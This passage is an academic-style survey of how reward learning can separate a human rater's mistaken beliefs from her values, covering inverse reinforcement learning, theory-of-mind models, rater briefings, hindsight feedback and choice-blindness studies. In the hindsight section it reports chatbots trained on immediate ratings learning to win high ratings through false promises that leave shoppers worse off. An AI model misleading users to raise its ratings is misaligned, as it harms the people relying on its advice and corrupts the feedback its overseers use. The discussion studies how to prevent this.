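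The error is the difference in probability times the difference in outcome, or $0.01 \times 5{,}000$. In the original example the outcomes were only 27 points apart, so one percentage point hardly mattered. A small error about a rater's beliefs is therefore likely to be harmless when the disputed event has little effect on the outcome, but dangerous when she is weighing a large benefit against a rare disaster, as people do when they judge medical treatments.

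The two papers also define a small error in the reward differently. Hong and colleagues measure the numerical difference between the rewards. Skalse and Abate object that reward functions can be almost equal numerically and still rank policies in opposite orders. The three-state example supports their objection, since with a terminal reward of 1,000, changing the reward in one state by only 3 points turned the best policy into the worst. However, their theorem describes the worst case, so a single pair of reward functions like this is enough to rule out a guarantee. They suggest that a developer might avoid this problem by considering fewer reward functions, provided that the true one is still among them.

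Even a well-chosen restriction can leave a sizeable error. In the first bridge example, the rater believes the risk of collapse is 2 per cent and the developer assumes 1. Suppose he knows that only arrival, time and a collapse matter to her, and knows how much she values the first two. He will then infer that a collapse is worth −47 to her, more than twice the true figure of −20, because he has to explain her caution with half the risk. The robot still crosses this bridge, but it might refuse another one that she would want it to use. In a longer paper, Skalse and Abate cite experiments from 2021 by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models of people led to large errors in the inferred reward and better models reduced them.

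## Estimating beliefs and values together

A developer who wrongly assumes what a rater believes can badly misjudge what she wants. He could estimate her beliefs instead, but he cannot do this from her choices alone, so every method adds an assumption about her or a new kind of data.

### Learning beliefs from known goals

Suppose Ann steers the robot through the corridor herself, and the developer tells her where to take it. From cell 1 she goes right when the goal is cell 2 or 3, but pushes left when it is cell 4 or 5. Because the developer set the goals, he can't explain her pushing left as a sign of what she wants. It makes sense if she thinks that the left side of cell 1 leads to cell 5. If she later pushes left from cell 1 when she has chosen the goal herself, he can guess that she wants to reach the far end.

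Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this idea into an algorithm. They assume that a person chooses actions by the logistic rule. In task $i$, she takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q_i(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q_i(s,a')}}, \qquad Q_i(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\bigr]$$

Here $R_i$ is the known reward for the task, $T$ is the dynamics she believes in, and $V_i$ is the value function that follows from $R_i$ and $T$. The program searches for the single $T$ that makes her actions most probable across all the tasks. It then holds $T$ fixed and infers her rewards in new tasks.

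One training task is not enough, because the program could fit any action by assuming that she expected it to lead straight to the goal. With several goals, the same $T$ has to fit her actions in all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried allowing only beliefs in which each move leads to a state the robot could actually reach in one move from its current state. This restriction helped in some simulations, but it would rule out Ann's belief, since no real move leads from cell 1 to cell 5.

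In a simulated 7-by-7 grid, the program had to work out the beliefs of a person who had mixed up the controls. It did better when it had more training goals and when she had mixed up the controls in the same way everywhere. The researchers then inferred unknown rewards from such a person's moves. A standard method failed when it assumed she understood the controls, but recovered the rewards accurately when it used the learned beliefs. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time, without known goals, did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first from known goals.

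Twelve people also played Lunar Lander, with nine possible landing sites. Their key presses suited a slower version of the game than the real one, so the program replaced each key press with the action that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less (both p < 0.0001). Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

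The method separates beliefs from values by assuming that a person acts sensibly on their beliefs and that those beliefs stay the same from task to task. The Lunar Lander players may not meet the first assumption. They made 18 actions a minute without help, compared with 84 with help. Someone who understood the physics perfectly but couldn't react in time might also play as if the game were slower, and explaining the physics to them wouldn't change how they played. The experiment also tested only whether the program could assist people, not whether it could infer unknown rewards.

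A reviewer for NIPS, which published the paper, asked how to get people to pursue a given reward in a real application. This is easier with raters, because a developer can ask them to judge clips by a stated goal.

### Inferring both from ratings

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, do without known goals. They ask people to rate a robot's behaviour and infer the reward function and the believed dynamics together. They assume that a rater works out what she would have the robot do, given her wishes and her beliefs about it, and rates the robot by how closely it complies. For a trajectory of $n$ steps, the expected rating is

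$$g = g_{\max}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

where $g_{\max}$ is the top rating and $\pi$ is the policy she has in mind, with some randomness. If she would have chosen each of the robot's actions with a probability of 80 per cent, the robot gets 80 per cent of the top rating. The program starts with a rough guess about her reward function and her beliefs, and adjusts both until the predicted ratings match the real ones.

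The test used another 7-by-7 grid, with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. One simulated rater thought that up and down were reversed, and another had all four directions wrong. The table gives the distance between the inferred rewards and the true ones, so lower is better.

| Method | Up and down reversed | All directions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and Zhang's method | 12.17 | 12.61 |
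| Variant of an older method that infers both | 16.43 | 17.62 |
| Gong and Zhang's method, assuming correct beliefs | 26.72 | 23.96 |
| Standard method, assuming correct beliefs | 23.32 | 28.02 |

When the rater had up and down reversed, the estimates from the two methods that assumed correct beliefs moved towards the opposite of what she wanted. A single column of the grid shows why. If she wants the robot at the top but thinks "down" moves it up, she approves of "down" in every cell. So does a rater who understands the controls and wants the robot at the bottom.

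These two raters differ only in how strongly they approve. If the only reward is at the goal and a rater discounts the future, her preferences weaken with distance from the goal. The confused rater therefore feels most strongly near the top, and the other near the bottom. So the method depends heavily on the right formula for converting strength of preference into ratings. If real raters use the scale differently than the formula assumes, the program may choose the wrong explanation.

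Gong and Zhang also tried the method with people. A robot had to fetch coffee, sometimes in the rain, and could carry an umbrella at the risk of spilling the coffee. One group of participants saw a humanoid robot and the other saw a plainer mobile robot, in the same seven demonstrations. After the researchers removed unreliable responses, 12 people remained in each group.

Before watching, people answered two questions on a five-point scale. They thought the umbrella was more likely to make the humanoid spill (3.58 against 2.92, p = 0.047), although the researchers had programmed the humanoid to spill less. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83, p = 0.027). The method inferred both differences from the ratings. The version that assumed people's beliefs were correct instead inferred that they cared less about the humanoid getting wet. The groups were small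 and the check covers only the direction of two differences, but few studies of this kind have any independent measure of what people believed and wanted.

Gong and Zhang argue that Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result doesn't apply here, because it concerns people whose way of reasoning is unknown. They concede that several combinations of beliefs and rewards can still fit the same ratings, and that their starting assumptions help choose among those combinations.

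### Two people with the same values

The remaining freedom is large, even when the observer knows exactly how someone reasons. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study people who look ahead and choose actions by the logistic rule. Take any such person's policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ of the state. They prove that the reward

$$r(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

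produces exactly that policy, with $v$ as the value function. (Setting $v$ to 0 gives the degenerate reward that Rawat and Rust describe.) Cao and colleagues treat the dynamics $T$ as known, but nothing in the formula requires $T$ to be true. Whatever we suppose she believes about the dynamics, some reward will therefore explain her actions.

Observing a second person can remove this freedom. Suppose two people have the same reward function but different discount factors or different dynamics. Writing the formula for each of them and subtracting makes the reward cancel:

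$$\ln\frac{\pi_1(a \mid s)}{\pi_2(a \mid s)} = \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} T_1(s' \mid s,a)\,v_1(s') - v_1(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} T_2(s' \mid s,a)\,v_2(s') + v_2(s)$$

The observer can measure the left side, so this is a set of linear equations for the two unknown value functions, with one equation for each action in each state. If the two situations differ enough, the equations determine at least one value function up to a constant, and therefore also the reward up to a constant.

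The corridor shows what "enough" means. Suppose for simplicity that the robot can also leave cell 5. Ann thinks the ends are joined and Cara knows they are walls, but both women want the same things and discount the future at the same rate. They disagree only about where moves off the ends lead. Now add potential shaping with the same potential in cells 1 and 5. Ann thinks a move left from cell 1 ends in cell 5, and Cara knows it ends in cell 1, but the shaping is the same either way. It changes neither woman's behaviour, so observing both of them does not rule it out. Observing two people who both know about the walls but discount the future at different rates would determine the reward up to a constant.

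The result requires that the two people have the same reward function and that the observer know each one's discount factor and dynamics. If their values differ, there may be no reward that fits both, and the observer would at least learn that something was wrong. If a reward does fit both, it may not be either person's actual reward. Cao and colleagues also note that when the two situations differ only slightly, small errors in the measured probabilities can lead to large errors in the reward.

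A developer who can't find two people with the same values could observe one person in several environments. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the observer can choose any dynamics, a small number of environments reveals the reward up to its unit and an added constant. They assume the person acts optimally in each environment, which requires her to understand its rules. If Ann keeps believing that the ends are joined whatever the developer tells her, he will misread her in every environment.

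### How people read one another

People seem to work out each other's beliefs and wishes routinely, with much less data. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) proposed a model of how they do it. In its best-known example, a hungry student walks past a Korean food truck to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Neither a preference for Korean food nor one for Lebanese food would explain both the detour and the return, so observers tend to conclude that he was hoping for a third truck, which had not come that day.

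The model compares combinations of a belief $b$ and a desire $d$ by Bayes' rule:

$$P(b, d \mid \text{path}) \propto P(\text{path} \mid b, d)\, P(b)\, P(d)$$

Calculating $P(\text{path} \mid b, d)$ requires assuming that the student plans sensibly, given what he wants and believes. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe call this the principle of rationality in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*. In *The Development of Joint Belief-Desire Inferences*, Richardson, Baker and colleagues report that adults infer beliefs and desires together from a path, and that a Bayesian model explains their inferences well. A later version of the model, in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* by Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), also infers what the person being watched could see.

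This is evidence about how people attribute beliefs and desires, not about whether they do so correctly. The student was an animated figure with no real beliefs to check their answers against. If he had been wandering aimlessly, the model and the observers could have made the same mistake. The observers also had a lot of help, because they could see when the building blocked his view. An observer couldn't tell from Ann's surroundings that she thinks the corridor wraps around.

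Emotional reactions can also help show what someone believes and wants. In *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018) varied whether a person had wanted, expected or caused an outcome, and asked participants to judge her state of mind from her reactions. Participants could tell what she had wanted in every case, but their success at inferring her beliefs varied. A developer could similarly note whether the way a clip continues surprises a rater, though mild surprise may be hard to detect in someone who judges hundreds of clips a day.

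### Briefing the rater

A developer who controls the task can also try to change the rater's beliefs and see whether her choices change. Suppose segment A shows a robot taking a short path along a cliff edge, and segment B shows it taking a longer path inland. The rater picks A 73 per cent of the time, which gives a score difference of $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about +1. After the developer tells her that the edge is slippery, she picks A only 27 per cent of the time, and the difference becomes about −1. If the new information changed only her beliefs, that change lowered the difference by about 2.

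That doesn't reveal her values. Let $u$ be what the time saved is worth to her, $L$ how bad a fall would be, and $p$ her estimate of the chance of a fall. The difference between the scores is then $u - pL$. All three raters below would give the same answers before and after the briefing.

| Believed risk before | Believed risk after | Cost of a fall, $L$ | Worth of the time saved, $u$ | Highest risk worth taking |
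|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 10% | 50% | 5 | 1.5 | 30% |
| 40% | 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |

Suppose the real risk is 25 per cent, and the word "slippery" made all three raters overestimate it. The robot should then take the long way for the first rater and the short way for the other two.

If the developer knows what the rater believes after the briefing, and that belief is true, he can rely on her second answer. A difference of −1 then means that she really would want the robot to take the long way here, whatever $u$ and $L$ are. To know what she would want on a path with a different risk, he also needs to know what she believed before the briefing. He can then solve the two equations for $u$ and $L$.

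The developer could get these numbers by asking for her forecasts, perhaps with one of the methods economists use to reward honest answers. This works if she reports the same risk that she uses when she compares the clips, but she might not. If she simply dislikes cliffs, she may report a high risk to justify her choice, and the developer would then mistake her dislike for a belief about the risk. He also has to know which events to ask about.

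In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tried such a briefing on 211 people, most of them students. Participants helped plan a route for an elf, Elfie, who wanted a cookie and had to avoid holes. Everyone saw pictures of both grassy and icy ground, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of them. They told a random half of each group that the ground was stable and the other half that it was slippery. Participants never saw Elfie move, so they could not learn by watching which was true.

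Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a path beside the holes. They then gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging points on a route to correct it, or placing obstacles that forced Elfie to plan again. The researchers measured how closely this feedback matched the best routes for slippery ground. Dandekar and colleagues had already changed people's choices by changing what they thought of the agent, but the briefing in this study was about the ground.

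| | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the "stable" briefing on the believed risk | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| Effect on feedback through the believed risk | −0.59 | −0.33 |
| Remaining effect on feedback | −0.48 | −0.66 |

All figures are in standard deviations, and all effects are statistically significant. The briefing changed people's beliefs, and those beliefs predicted their feedback. The researchers found no sign that the effect depended on the kind of feedback, so a developer can't avoid the problem by asking for corrections instead of comparisons.

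The last row gives a reason for caution about using briefings to measure beliefs. Believed risk accounted for about 55 per cent of the sum of the two effects on feedback on grass, and only a third on ice. Some of the rest may also be due to beliefs, since a single rating on a five-point scale is a crude measure. But the briefings may have done more than inform people. Shaheen and colleagues tried to describe the ground without telling anyone what to do, yet one text began "Relax" and the other "BE CAREFUL!". Some participants may have chosen the longer route because the text made them anxious, or because they thought the researchers wanted them to. In the cliff example, the developer would have counted these influences as part of the belief effect of 2.

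### Judging after the consequences

A rater has less to forecast if she sees the outcome before she judges. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot has information on the features of three products, and the shopper has to ask about them. If she rates the chatbot as soon as the conversation ends, her rating depends on what she expects of her purchase, and the chatbot can raise the rating by making false promises.

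In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, Liang and colleagues show the rater a simulated outcome before she gives her rating, such as whether the television she bought has the resolution she needed. To train the chatbots, they used a language model to play the shopper and simulate the outcomes. They scored the shopper's real benefit as −1 for a purchase that lacks the required feature, 0 for no purchase, and 1 for the cheapest suitable product. In one set of runs, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings got an average rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average benefit of −0.71. Training with simulated hindsight lowered the average rating to 0.41 and raised the average benefit to 0.18.

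Two hundred people then tested two trained chatbots. Each person received a requirement for a product, talked to a chatbot, and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot on a five-point scale immediately afterwards, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Rating in hindsight | Real benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
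| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings in hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People rated both chatbots about equally at first, so these ratings would not have shown which one was serving them better. The fall in the first chatbot's rating from 3.74 to 2.65 is a rough measure of how much it had misled them. It is rough because people who did not buy anything learned nothing new before their second rating, so a chatbot that talked them out of good purchases would have kept its high ratings.

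Hindsight works for the same reason as letting trajectories run until the task is over, since little then remains for the rater to forecast. Liang and colleagues prove that if she sees $N$ steps of the consequences and chooses by the logistic rule, the steps she doesn't see can change the score difference by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards. If these are one point apart and the discount factor is 0.9, the limit is 9 when she sees no consequences, and 0.05 after 50 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 it is still about 60 after 50 steps, so slow consequences require a lot of hindsight.

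The method simulates outcomes because few developers can wait that long for real ones. The simulator does not see the conversation, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by lying to the shopper. Liang and colleagues found that the average benefit stayed positive, at 0.12, even when a chatbot's own small model was the simulator. But a simulator can also be wrong. In the back-pain example, a simulator that made the same mistake as the rater would show patients recovering after rest, and her ratings would still train the language model to recommend rest.

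## Whether there is a correct split to find

Every method of estimating a rater's beliefs and values assumes that she has both, and that she had them before anyone asked her to compare two clips. Some decision theorists and philosophers agree that beliefs are real states of mind, which choices measure imperfectly. Others treat the probability in a utility formula as a convention, or hold that a person's beliefs and desires are whichever ones make the best sense of her as a whole. If there is no fact about how much of a choice is belief, a developer can't get the split wrong but still has to decide what the robot will do.

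### Beliefs as real states

In his 2022 paper, Tsakas assumes that the paralysed man's wife has an actual belief about his recovery. He defends this assumption on the grounds that other people need to know what she believes. Suppose the husband's employer wants to rely on her opinion, and will extend his contract only if his chance of recovering is above 80 per cent. Her choice of insurance fits a belief of either 90 or 10 per cent, but the employer needs to know which she holds.

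That is a good reason to want there to be an actual belief, but a weaker reason to think there is one. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek gave a more direct argument in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007). They imagine a monk so detached that he has no preferences. He can still be more confident of one thing than of another, so his degrees of belief can't consist of facts about his preferences. They conclude that degree of belief is a basic concept, which we understand through its connections to evidence, action and other things, without defining it in terms of any of them.

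Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue against the idea that preferences determine which beliefs and desires a person has. Theorems like Savage's prove that certain people can be represented as maximising expected utility, but a possible representation need not be accurate. A bank machine, for example, can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants Irene Adler to be in peril and knows which plan would put her there, yet he prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are unchanged, the theorem still assigns him his old beliefs and desires. Perhaps no mind could work like that, but ruling it out requires an assumption about minds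 that the theorem doesn't supply.

If beliefs are real, choices are only one kind of evidence about them, and sometimes poor evidence. Meacham and Weisberg note that many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would sooner leave the room than brush one off the desk. A program that explains every choice by beliefs and rewards would have to infer that these people think cockroaches are dangerous, or that they place a high value on being away from them. One can always stretch "utility" to cover impulses and habits in this way, but it then means only the part of a preference that beliefs don't explain, which may include much that the person would not call a value.

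Measuring a belief can also affect the event the belief is about. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* points out that a person's confidence in an event can differ from her confidence that it would happen if she bet on it. For example, a woman might help her husband more with his exercises if she had bet on his recovery.

### Probability as a convention

Tsakas also describes an early view among theorists that it doesn't matter which split is correct, because every division of preferences into tastes and probabilities predicts the same choices between acts. They treated state-independent utility as a convenient way to make the division, even though the resulting probabilities may differ from what the person really thinks. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, agrees that this is a convention but argues that the choice matters because the probabilities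 need not represent anyone's beliefs, as with the trader whose probabilities changed when the bets were in yen instead of dollars.

The philosopher Lyle Zynda showed in 2000 that even describing beliefs as probabilities is optional. Replace each probability $p$ with $b = 9p + 1$, so that beliefs run from 1 to 10. Then change the rule for scoring an act as well:

$$\sum_s \bigl(b(s) - 1\bigr)\,u(s, f(s)) = 9 \sum_s p(s)\,u(s, f(s))$$

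The new score is always nine times the old one, so it ranks acts the same way. But the new beliefs break the laws of probability. Two incompatible events with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3 get 2.8 and 3.7, while the event that one or the other happens gets 5.5 instead of their sum, 6.5. Zynda concluded that even if we can represent someone as having probabilities, they may not actually have them. We can use preferences to describe someone as having probabilities only if we don't take the numbers literally, or if we have some further reason, such as simplicity, to prefer that description.

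Conventionalism is attractive because it requires no claims about anything unobservable. Meacham and Weisberg object that we can define "degree of belief" however we like, but we then need a reason to think the defined quantity has anything to do with belief. The objection is especially strong when an agent acts on the result. If a developer adopts the convention that every rater knows the rules of the corridor, he treats Ann as if she were Ben, and the robot earns nothing for her.

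A conventionalist can find a reason to prefer one split by collecting more kinds of choices. Tsakas shows that his proxy method can also be used by people who deny that there are actual beliefs. They can treat the number it yields as a parameter in a model of the wife's choices about both the drug and the recovery. Similarly, a developer who tells both raters about the wall, and finds that only Ann changes her answer, can treat them differently without claiming to know what is in their heads. But if he can't collect those further choices, conventionalism gives him no reason to prefer one split to another.

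### Beliefs and desires as the best interpretation

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl throughout his life. Lewis asks how these facts determine what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. He answers that the right account is the one that best fits our common-sense theory of persons, which he sets out as six principles.

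Two of Lewis's principles concern the split between beliefs and desires. The Rationalization Principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does, ideally by making his actions maximise expected utility. The Principle of Charity, which Lewis takes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, requires that Karl believe and desire what he ought to, by our standards. Lewis's improved version allows for honest mistakes. It requires that some common way of learning from evidence would lead us to our beliefs, given our evidence, and Karl to his, given his. It also requires that some common set of basic values would produce both our desires and his, given what each of us believes. The match need only be approximate, since upbringing can change how people reason and what they like.

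Charity can help us tell Ann from Ben when their choices are not enough to do so. If a rater has spent years playing video games in which the edges of the screen join up, we would probably have made the same mistake about the corridor in her place. If she has watched the robot bump into the wall a hundred times, it would be uncharitable to say she expects it to pass through, and a fondness for cell 1 becomes the better explanation. Charity is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said we would need, and it makes a rater's history relevant evidence. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) added that he had put the problem too individualistically. He turns to "Karl and others of his kind", which suggests that one should also look at how such states of mind work in other people.

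*Radical interpretation and decision theory* argues that these principles don't pick out a single interpretation. What counts as charitable depends on the interpreter, so three people with different desires and evidence would interpret the same person in three ways. Decision theory was supposed to help, and Bolker's theorem, which derives beliefs and desires from preferences, impressed both Lewis and Davidson. But the paper argues that any method based on existing decision theories will leave several interpretations open, fail to apply to ordinary people, or require information that the interpreter can't have. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* replies that many common objections to Lewis's theory rest on misunderstandings of it.

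Davidson accepted that several interpretations could be equally good, and compared the differences between them to those between Fahrenheit and Centigrade. The comparison works if the interpretations agree about everything that matters, as two temperature scales do, but it fails for Ann and Ben, because the robot should go right for one of them and left for the other. Lewis was stricter. He thought that some indeterminacy may belong to the person, as in the confused desires of a compulsive thief, but that if more than that remains, we have not yet found all the principles.

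### A value with no clear object

So far, correcting a rater's beliefs has left her values intact. Ann wants the robot to reach cell 5, which exists both in the corridor she imagines and in the real one. Many values are harder to transfer. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that human values are functions of the hidden variables in people's models of the world. For instance, people want their friends to be well, not just to see evidence that they are. "Friend" and "well" are terms in a person's model, and a better model may not contain anything that matches them.

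Suppose a woman cares about Sam, whom she knows only through years of letters. She wants her assistant program to help him when it can, even if that leaves her worse off. The program finds out that Sam doesn't exist and that three employees of a letter-writing company have taken turns writing to her. The program can correct her false belief, but it still has to decide whom to help. Her value may now apply to all three writers, to the one who wrote the letters she loved best, or to nobody. The program can't tell which from her earlier choices, because she made them all when she thought there was one person. In Lang and Forré's model, the developer would have to enter the true strength of the feature "Sam is well", but no such number exists.

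Peter de Blanc described the same problem for artificial agents in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent whose goal refers to the states of one model may replace that model with a better one, in which the goal is no longer well defined. He proposed translating between the models by matching how their states behave. If $\phi(s \mid s')$ is the degree to which a new state $s'$ corresponds to an old state $s$, the agent can give the new state the utility

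$$u'(s') = \sum_s \phi(s \mid s')\, u(s)$$

It chooses $\phi$ so that actions have effects in the old model that are as similar as possible to those in the new one.

This would give the program an answer, though perhaps a bad one, because a translation that preserves how things behave needn't preserve what made them matter. The whole arrangement of three writers and their shared file of notes behaves most like Sam, since it answers every letter and remembers the earlier ones. But if she cared about Sam because he had feelings, the arrangement is the wrong thing to care about, since it has no feelings apart from those of the writers.

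The program could tell the woman the truth and ask what she wants now. She may need time to decide, and her decision may depend on how the program tells her. Someone who thinks values are real could say that she is finding out what she cared about all along. It seems at least as natural to say that she is forming a new value, shaped by her old one.

### Preferences formed in the asking

Psychologists have long argued that people form many of their preferences while answering questions about them. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and none mentioned position as a reason. A program that had to explain these choices would attribute them to a preference for the right-hand side or a belief that the stockings there were better, and both explanations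 would probably be wrong.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people who compare AI responses know what they have chosen. Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs of responses from a widely used dataset. After each choice, a new page showed only one response, without an A or B label, under the words "You selected this response as the better one". On half the trials, participants had to explain their choice. On four trials per person, the page secretly showed the response they had rejected.

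People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 per cent went undetected. Wu sorted the explanations by which response they fitted:

| Explanation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Says that this is not the response the person chose | 18 | 9% |
| Fits the response the person had actually chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Fits the response the person had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

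One participant chose an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the answer they had rejected, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

The result is a warning to developers who hope to separate beliefs from values by asking raters for their reasons. At least a fifth of these explanations justified a choice the person had not made. The experiment reveals less about the choices themselves. Each swap came after the person had chosen, and ordinary training data would contain the original choice. Wu didn't ask anyone to judge the same pair twice, so the people might have chosen the same way again. About a third of the explanations fitted the original choice, which suggests that these people still had their reasons even though they didn't report the swap. Nine people who never objected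 during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so silence doesn't always mean that someone noticed nothing. (Language models did most of the sorting, with some manual checks.)

The subject matter probably also mattered. The participants had no stake in these short texts, and agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time. Wu reports that in an earlier study of moral attitudes, people missed about 67 per cent of swaps, a smaller share than here. People may have settled views on some questions and decide others on the spot.

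Wu also cites evidence that a swap can change what people want. In earlier experiments, people who mistakenly thought they had chosen a face were more likely to choose it later, and voters changed how they intended to vote after researchers secretly reversed their survey answers. In both cases, a false belief about a past choice produced a preference. Correcting the belief afterwards might not undo the preference, and it isn't clear that a developer should want it to.

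### The rational agent inside

Many economists who study mistaken choices assume that people have consistent underlying preferences, which can be recovered by removing the errors. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They say that it pictures a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology does not support the idea of such an agent. In their main example, Joe chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is at the front. They argue that even with perfect information, attention and self-control, he might feel more like having cake when it is in front of him. This would not be an error of reasoning, so removing errors would not reveal which of the two he "really" prefers.

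The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that one can correct for mistakes without believing in an inner agent. Someone who drinks from a bottle without knowing it contains poison is making a mistake, and we can see that without a theory of her hidden self. This seems right for factual errors, which matter most for Ann and the bridge, but it doesn't help with Joe, who has made no mistake about the cake. In 2009, B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed ranking one option above another only if people never choose the second when both are available, whatever the setting. This avoids assuming hidden preferences, but it leaves cake and fruit unranked.

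### What the robot should do

Suppose the robot is in cell 2, and the developer can't tell whether the rater is like Ann or like Ben. With the rewards and the discount factor of one half from the original corridor, its main options are worth the following:

| What the robot does | Worth to Ann | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the treasure | 1 | 1 |
| Goes to cell 1 and stays there | 0 | 3.5 |
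| Goes to cell 1, then to the treasure | 0.25 | 2 |

If beliefs are real states, there is a fact about whether the rater knows about the wall, and the developer can assign it a probability. If both possibilities are equally likely, going to cell 1 and staying there is worth 1.75 on average, more than either alternative. Finding out first whether she knows would raise the average to 2.25, because the robot could then choose the best action for her. Asking her is therefore worthwhile if the question itself lowers the average by less than half a point.

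A conventionalist would also want to ask her, but would treat her answer as another choice to predict, not as evidence of what she had believed all along. If she can't answer, he has no fact to assign probabilities to. He can only choose a convention openly, based on what it would make the robot do.

An interpretationist would look into her history before deciding. If both interpretations still fit equally well, there may be no further fact to find, and even odds would then not express uncertainty about anything real. For such cases, Nau's work on incomplete preferences represents a person by a set of probabilities and utilities, and counts one option as better than another only if it is at least as good under all of them. By this rule, going to the treasure is better than pacing between cells 2 and 3, which is worth nothing to either rater. The rule does not rank the three options in the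 table, because Ann and Ben order them in opposite ways.

If the rater has no settled view about cell 1 until someone asks, the wording of the question will partly determine where the robot goes. Sugden's answer to unstable preferences is to give people the opportunity to choose for themselves. In the corridor, that would mean telling the rater about the wall and letting her steer the robot.
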